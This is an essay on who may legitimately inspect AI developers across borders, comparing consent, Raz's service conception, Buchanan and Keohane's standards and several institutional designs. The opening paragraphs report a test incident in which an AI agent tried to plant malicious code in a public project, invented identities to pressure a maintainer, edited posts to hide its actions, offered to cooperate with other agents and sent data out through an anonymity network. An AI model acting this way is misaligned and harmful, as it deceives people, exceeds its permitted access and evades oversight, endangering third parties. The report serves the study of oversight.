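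In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it publicly, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also left messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same task, and later agents found and used its accounts. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though it said harm had been narrowly avoided in several cases.

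AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they did not break out of a sealed environment. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking, to see the most that the models could do. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and nobody was monitoring the runs live. A mistake in some of the instructions led agents to believe that the task had no legitimate solution, although agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. AISI's security staff noticed on 28 July, three days after the first such action, when data began leaving through an anonymity network, and they stopped everything within about an hour.

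Later experiments suggest that much of the fault lay with the model. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that when Anthropic replayed the episode from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 launched the attack in 83 per cent of the replays, against 0 to 13 per cent for three other models. AISI found that telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real person with no part in the test did not make it attack less often. But Anthropic said that its own systems would have flagged the behaviour at once (The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026)). If so, the outside tester was less well protected than the company it was checking.

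Britain's legal position would also have been worse than America's after the Medicare intrusion, because AISI is part of the British government and OpenAI is a private company. International law treats AISI's actions as Britain's own, so Germany could have complained about Britain's conduct if the malicious code had spread to companies in Germany.

AISI disclosed the incident, told GitHub, which hosted the project, and said it intended to work with METR, an independent evaluation organisation, on an outside review. It now requires staff to justify giving agents internet access and is building monitoring that can block an agent during a test. A home state could fairly ask for such precautions before letting a foreign institute test an unreleased model. These precautions would give Washington a better reason for setting conditions than the company's nationality.

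## Who could legitimately judge a home state

Better precautions would make Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) a safer tester, but they would not give it the right to test a company that refused. A chemist who finds salmonella in a restaurant kitchen has good reason to close the restaurant, but only a health inspector may close it. Most arguments for external oversight offer the same kind of reason, that the danger is real and the home state is doing too little. In his 1999 article "Justification and Legitimacy", the American philosopher A. John Simmons distinguished between showing that an institution is worth having and showing that it may command a particular person. A world AI inspectorate might be worth having but have no right to command the United States if the United States never joined it. Philosophers disagree about where such a right could come from.

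### Consent

International law traditionally gives an institution authority over a state because the state accepted that authority, usually by treaty. Consent is easy to check, and it protects small states from rules that large ones write for them. On this account, a home state that never consented can legitimately refuse any inspection.

But governments sign treaties for people they may never have consulted, and weak governments sometimes sign because the consequences of refusing would be too severe, as Iraq did after losing a war in 1991. With AI, the account has the further problem that it requires consent from the state that hosts the danger but not from the people exposed to it, such as Australians, who never agreed to have an American AI agent in their Medicare portal.

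An international institution can have limited legal standing against states that have not joined it. In 1948 members of a Zionist group assassinated Folke Bernadotte, the UN's mediator in Palestine, in Jerusalem. In April 1949, before Israel had joined the UN, the International Court of Justice said that the UN could claim damages. It reasoned that fifty states, the vast majority of those then existing, had the power to create an organisation whose legal existence non-members also had to accept. An AI institution with nearly universal membership might bring a similar claim against a home state that had stayed out. The 21 governments behind the September call are too few for that, and the precedent covers only claims for damage, not inspections.

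### Doing better by following

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that an authority is normally legitimate if people who follow its directives act better on the reasons they already have than they would by relying on their own judgement. He did not think authority had to rest on consent. A skier who wants to stay alive, for example, is safer obeying the avalanche service's closures than judging the snow herself. The service therefore has authority over her on avalanche risk, but not on unrelated matters such as her career.

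The United States already has reason to keep its companies' AI agents out of foreign hospitals. If an international body were better than American officials at judging whether a developer had sealed its test environment, Raz's test would give that body some authority, even if the United States had never signed an agreement. The body would have no authority over how much Americans should risk for a cancer drug, because Raz added that on some matters it is more important that people decide for themselves than that they decide well. Michael Walzer's argument for self-government applies to such matters, but it is hard to see why a country should have the same freedom to decide how many intrusions its neighbours put up with.

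It is hard to know whether the test has been met. A new inspectorate would have no track record, American testers may know more than anyone it could hire, and the British institute lost control of agents it was testing. Raz's account also gives a clearer reason for a government to listen to a better judge than for third parties to force it to listen. His account suits a body that publishes technical findings and earns a reputation before anyone gives it power.

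### Buchanan and Keohane's standard

In "The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions" (2006), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane proposed a test of whether global institutions are legitimate. They started from the purpose of such judgments, which is to help governments that disagree about justice agree on which institutions deserve support. If governments supported only perfectly just institutions, they would have none, and if they supported an institution only while it served their interests, it would collapse at the first dispute.

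Buchanan and Keohane rejected state consent as a sufficient test because many governments don't represent their people, and they thought worldwide democracy was out of reach for now. They asked instead whether:

- democratic states continue to consent to the institution
- it avoids persistent violations of the most basic human rights
- it provides benefits that states could not get without it
- its conduct matches its own procedures and stated goals
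- outsiders can find out what it does, check its claims and challenge the terms on which it answers for itself

The 21 governments' institution would struggle to meet the requirement of benefit, since it could not inspect the companies that worry its members most. Its claim over the United States would also be weak, because Americans would have no elected government in it to raise their complaints. China's refusal carries less weight under this standard, because its government is not democratic. But Chinese citizens would have no voice in the institution either, so it could hardly claim to act on their behalf. Reading the standard as permission to inspect China but not the United States would therefore be odd.

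The requirement of openness is hard for any AI inspectorate to meet, because inspectors have to keep developers' secrets and must not publish instructions for misuse. Yet outsiders need enough information to tell whether the inspectors are honest and competent. An inspectorate could publish its methods, how many visits it makes and the reasons for its decisions, while withholding technical details. Reviewers with security clearance could examine those.

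### Having a say

The American objection to a global regulator is that nobody elected it. Many democratic theorists would agree that this matters, but they disagree about who should get to vote. Some think everyone a decision affects should have a say in it, which for a frontier model means most of the world. Others would give a say only to the people the decision binds. American law binds OpenAI and not Kenyans, so on the narrower view Kenyans have no claim to vote on that law, even if it affects them.

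In "Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance" (2022), the Swedish political theorists Eva Erman and Markus Furendal object that writers on AI governance usually ask only whether it produces good outcomes. A committee might produce good rules and still have no right to impose them. Erman and Furendal treat AI governance as global and hold that legitimacy requires at least a democratic minimum, in which people can take part as equals in the decisions that govern them. They conclude that much existing global AI governance falls short of this.

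They also distinguish bodies that set political goals from bodies that carry out those goals under a mandate, which is useful for designing an inspectorate. Engineers can judge whether a test environment leaks without being elected, as long as they work under a mandate that the people concerned helped set. That mandate would not extend to deciding how large a chance of disaster is acceptable, which is a political choice.

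No institution gives the world's people an equal say. In the General Assembly, Nauru's vote counts as much as India's, and many delegates represent governments that nobody freely elected. The democratic objection therefore applies to every available judge, including the American government when it cut off Anthropic's foreign customers in June 2026.

### Answering before and after

Buchanan and Keohane had dealt directly with a state that refuses in "The Preventive Use of Force" (2004), published the year after the invasion of Iraq. They thought that force could sometimes be right against a grave danger that was not yet imminent, such as a sudden attack with weapons of mass destruction, but that no government should make that judgement unchecked. Their scheme works as follows:

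1. A state that wants to use force presents its evidence to the Security Council and agrees in advance to a later review.
2. After the action, an impartial commission enters the country and compares what it finds with what the state alleged.
3. If the allegations were unfounded, the state that acted pays a penalty, such as compensation.
4. If the action was justified, governments that opposed it must contribute to its costs.

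The last step penalizes blocking a good case as well as bringing a bad one. Buchanan and Keohane considered whether to keep the veto in such decisions, remove it, or let a coalition of democratic states decide if the Council did not. That coalition would exclude the United Arab Emirates, which signed the September call, and the US government would be unlikely to let other democracies judge an American company.

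The scheme suits inspections better than war, because a mistaken inspection mostly wastes time and perhaps exposes secrets, while compensation cannot revive people killed in a mistaken bombing. The accuser could also state its suspicion precisely beforehand, for example that a developer's test machines can still reach foreign networks, and the inspectors could check exactly that.

It would need two changes. First, reviewers should ask whether the evidence was good enough when the accuser requested the inspection, not whether inspectors found a danger, since a developer may fix the fault as soon as it hears that they are coming. Second, the compensation rules would have to let poor states request inspections. If Kenya had to cover the value of OpenAI's secrets before requesting one, it could never do so. A common fund could cover honest mistakes, with penalties only for governments that invented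 evidence or stole what they saw.

A state that wrongly blocks an inspection could still face consequences, even where nobody can force it to allow one. Suppose a commission considers an inspection of an American developer reasonable, the United States refuses it, and the developer's agents then damage a foreign hospital. An arbitrator could presume that the American government had been careless unless it proved otherwise. The United States would first have to accept the arbitrator, but other governments could draw the same conclusion without a tribunal when deciding what to let into their markets.

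### The designs compared

Proposals for AI institutions differ most in how they treat a state that stays out.

| Design | Who can start a check? | Who decides? | Who hears an appeal? | What happens to a state outside? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certification of countries | The certifying organisation | Its board, and then each member under its own trade law | Possibly trade tribunals | Members restrict trade with it |
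| An agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | The agency | A board of governments, then the Security Council | Arbitrators, except on the board's main finding | Little, unless suppliers cut it off |
| A treaty to halt superintelligence | The agency or a suspicious member | The agency, though a member may act alone as a last resort | Members have a disputes procedure | It loses chips, and may face sanctions, sabotage or force |
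| A narrow UN treaty on extreme risks | Negotiators would have to settle this | A scientific panel reviews which models the treaty covers | Negotiators would have to settle this | It has no part in the promised sharing of technology |
| The US–China incident channel | The government whose company's model caused the incident | Each government, for itself | Nobody | Nobody has promised to tell it anything |

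#### Certifying countries

The idea of certifying whole countries comes from *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023). An International AI Organization would set minimum standards and certify countries, rather than companies, whose regulators met them, so American officials would still inspect American developers. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified countries, and could stop selling those countries specialised chips. After some lead time, a country might also have to write these bans into its own law to keep its certificate. This would reverse the usual enforcement problem, because the bans would be enforced by default and governments would have to organise to avoid enforcing them.

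This design best answers the legal objection of a home state that never joined, because members only set conditions on their own trade. Trager and colleagues also want the board to include technical experts, civil society, and states both with and without frontier developers. They warn that governments might use monitoring to gain access to a developer's technology.

One of their models, the Financial Action Task Force, shows how such a system could treat outsiders. This group of about 40 members sets rules against money laundering. In 2000 and 2001 it publicly listed 23 countries and territories as uncooperative, including Nauru and Russia, although none was then a member. Most changed their laws to get off the list. In 2016 it gave the United States failing marks on some of its rules, including those on disclosing who owns companies, but did not list it. An AI organisation that behaved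 this way would find it hard to answer the critics' charge of selectivity.

The other problem is a lack of leverage over the United States. So many businesses use American models that a ban on goods made with them would cover much of world trade. Chip controls would not work against Washington, which already has a large say in who gets advanced chips. If the United States were not certified, it could complain to the World Trade Organization, but the organization's appeal judges have been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because Washington blocked new appointments. That weakens any American complaint about the lack of an appeal.

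#### An agency like the IAEA

The Norwegian prime minister had the IAEA in mind when he described the institution he wanted. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, urged people who favour the comparison to consider its limitations first. The most relevant limitation is that the agency's powers depend on what each state has accepted. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons open all their nuclear material to inspection, but the five recognised nuclear powers, including the United States and China, offer only the civilian sites they choose. An AI agency that copied this arrangement would thoroughly inspect most states but not the two home states that matter most.

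India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA inspects only particular facilities there, under separate agreements. Other countries restricted nuclear trade with all three to put pressure on them, but in 2008 the main suppliers made an exception for India. An AI developer's home state would see from India's case that a state can stay out, build the weapon and later recover much of the trade, if it is important enough.

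The International Atomic Energy Agency's procedures for members are better than its authority over non-members. A member government can put its case to the agency's 35-member board and take many disputes to arbitration. But it cannot arbitrate the board's finding that the agency cannot verify that no nuclear material has gone missing, and this finding sends a case to the Security Council. An AI agency should allow at least an independent technical review of such findings, because evidence about an AI model is likely to be more ambiguous than evidence about missing uranium.

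#### A network of institutes with power to pause

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) would give the decision to an international network of AI safety institutes. Developers above a threshold of computing power would undergo audits of their models, security and management, and the network could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable. The institutes already employ people who know how to test models, so the proposal does well on Raz's test. But they are part of their governments, and when the White House asked American developers in September 2026 to keep new models from Britain's institute, the institute's early access was uncertain for weeks. If a home state never signed the agreement, the network would have no more power against it than Britain's institute had then.

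#### A treaty to halt superintelligence

The most drastic proposal, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, would stop anyone from building AI far more capable than people. Published on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, it describes its drafters as "not well-versed in international law" and offers the text as an illustration for negotiators to rework. The treaty would limit how much computing power anyone may use for training and create a new agency to monitor chips and research. *Article III* of the draft notes that the IAEA existed for more than a decade before the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave it new work, whereas no comparable body exists for AI.

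Members would deny chips to non-members and try to persuade them to join. If a state continued a forbidden project, the draft would let members act against it whether or not it had signed. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about the research behind such a treaty, lists sanctions and the destruction of infrastructure among the possible measures. Under the draft, force is a last resort. Members should try milder steps first unless time is short, and must explain what they did. The draft relies on the right of self-defence.

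The legal argument fails for the same reasons that a strike on a data centre would be unlawful today. A treaty among twenty states cannot remove another state's protection against force, and UN members' duties under the Charter override their other treaties. The moral argument is stronger. If superintelligence would kill everyone, a state that builds it puts the whole world at risk without asking anyone's consent, so it can hardly insist that others need its consent to stop it.

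That reply depends on the danger being clear, and experts disagree about it. The draft also lets a member that fears a project judge the evidence and act on it alone, as Russia did in Georgia and Ukraine. Buchanan and Keohane's scheme would be a natural addition, since it would require a member to make its case to others beforehand and accept an independent review and penalties afterwards. This would discourage governments from using the treaty as a cover for old quarrels, though attacking a nuclear power would still not be sensible.

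#### A narrow core with a promise of access

In *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, a July paper for the Geneva foundation ICT4Peace, Stauffacher (2026) tries to win consent by limiting binding rules to loss of control and the misuse of advanced AI for biological, cyber or military harm. The rules would apply to models that were trained with roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations, ten to a hundred times the European Union's threshold, and that show abilities well beyond those of earlier models. Governments would cooperate voluntarily on testing and incident reports and decide everything else for themselves.

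His model is banking after the 2008 crisis. Governments agreed on extra safeguards for banks whose failure could bring down the world's financial system, and left most other banking rules to each country. The list of these banks includes American and Chinese ones, which their own governments supervise. Robert Trager (2026) also draws on finance in *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek translation of a December essay for Foreign Affairs. He sees little hope for now of a binding treaty between the United States and China on the pace of AI, and proposes a standards organisation modelled on the boards that govern global finance. Both countries already accept that kind of body, which is a good reason to try it. But banks need foreign partners to trust them, and a developer whose customers want the best model may feel less pressure to comply.

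Stauffacher notes that 118 countries belong to none of the major AI governance initiatives. He thinks most will reject binding rules if the countries that have the technology seem to be keeping others from getting it, so he would pair the rules with shared computing centres and open models that anyone can adapt. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the nuclear powers made a similar promise about peaceful nuclear technology, and many developing countries think they did not keep it.

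This bargain gives Kenya a reason to join, but it offers the United States and China very little, because they already have the technology and would bear most of the obligations. Stauffacher replies that no country loses much by agreeing to avoid outcomes that would endanger every country. That is true of the goal, but a government may still object to the threshold, since a rule that delays a model costs the developer money whether or not the model was dangerous. Stauffacher would leave regular review of the threshold to the UN's scientific panel on AI, whose members the General Assembly appointed in February 2026 although the United States voted against. Washington would probably not treat that panel as a neutral judge, even if its scientists were good.

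#### Audits of the development process

Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that constraints on how companies develop and deploy frontier AI can be designed to allow verification, reporting and independent audits. A common excuse for refusing oversight is that rules would bind honest states while others cheated. If these methods work, a home state can no longer say that nobody could check its rival. It can still object that the auditors have no authority over it, and a good audit method does not answer that objection. Audits may be most useful for making states more willing to join, since they would not have to rely on a rival's promise.

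### What the two leading home states have accepted

On 23 September 2026 Kratsios told the Security Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", the Center on International Cooperation reports. Two days later his government and China's agreed to something much smaller, a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents and regular talks on risks and benefits, according to the statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), but the Chinese statement still called it AI.

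Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, had proposed the alerts to a Chinese vice-premier in New York the weekend before. Neither government explained what counts as an incident, how the channel would work or which agency would use it, according to VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng*. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that the governments still had not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reported that the summit brought no major breakthrough, although some experts valued working groups that could keep problems from escalating.

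The two governments have gone a little further since. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected them to share good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump met Xi again in Shenzhen, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

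The channel fully satisfies the consent account, because each government takes on only what it has chosen. Bessent described it as a way for each side to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models, so the home state decides whether there is anything to report. Neither government has announced a right for the other to demand an explanation, or a neutral party to settle disagreements. Outsiders cannot check whether either side sends the warnings it should, so the channel does badly on Buchanan and Keohane's requirement of openness.

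Both governments may accept more oversight if the terms are equal. Under a 1987 treaty that banned their medium-range missiles, American inspectors watched the trucks leaving a Soviet missile plant while Soviet inspectors did the same at a factory in Utah (Uppsala University, 2026). The inspections lasted 13 years. The United States evidently considered foreign inspectors at an American factory compatible with its sovereignty, provided that Americans could inspect a Soviet one.

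The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty had no outside judge. When the United States accused Russia of building a banned missile, Russia denied it and made accusations of its own, and the United States withdrew in 2019. An AI agreement between Washington and Beijing could end the same way. A neutral panel of technical experts approved by both governments could at least establish the facts before either side withdrew.

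Other countries are not part of the channel between China and the United States. If a Chinese company's AI agent broke into a Kenyan hospital, China would not have to tell Kenya, even if it had told the United States. China or the United States could start warning other countries now, without a treaty or the other's permission.
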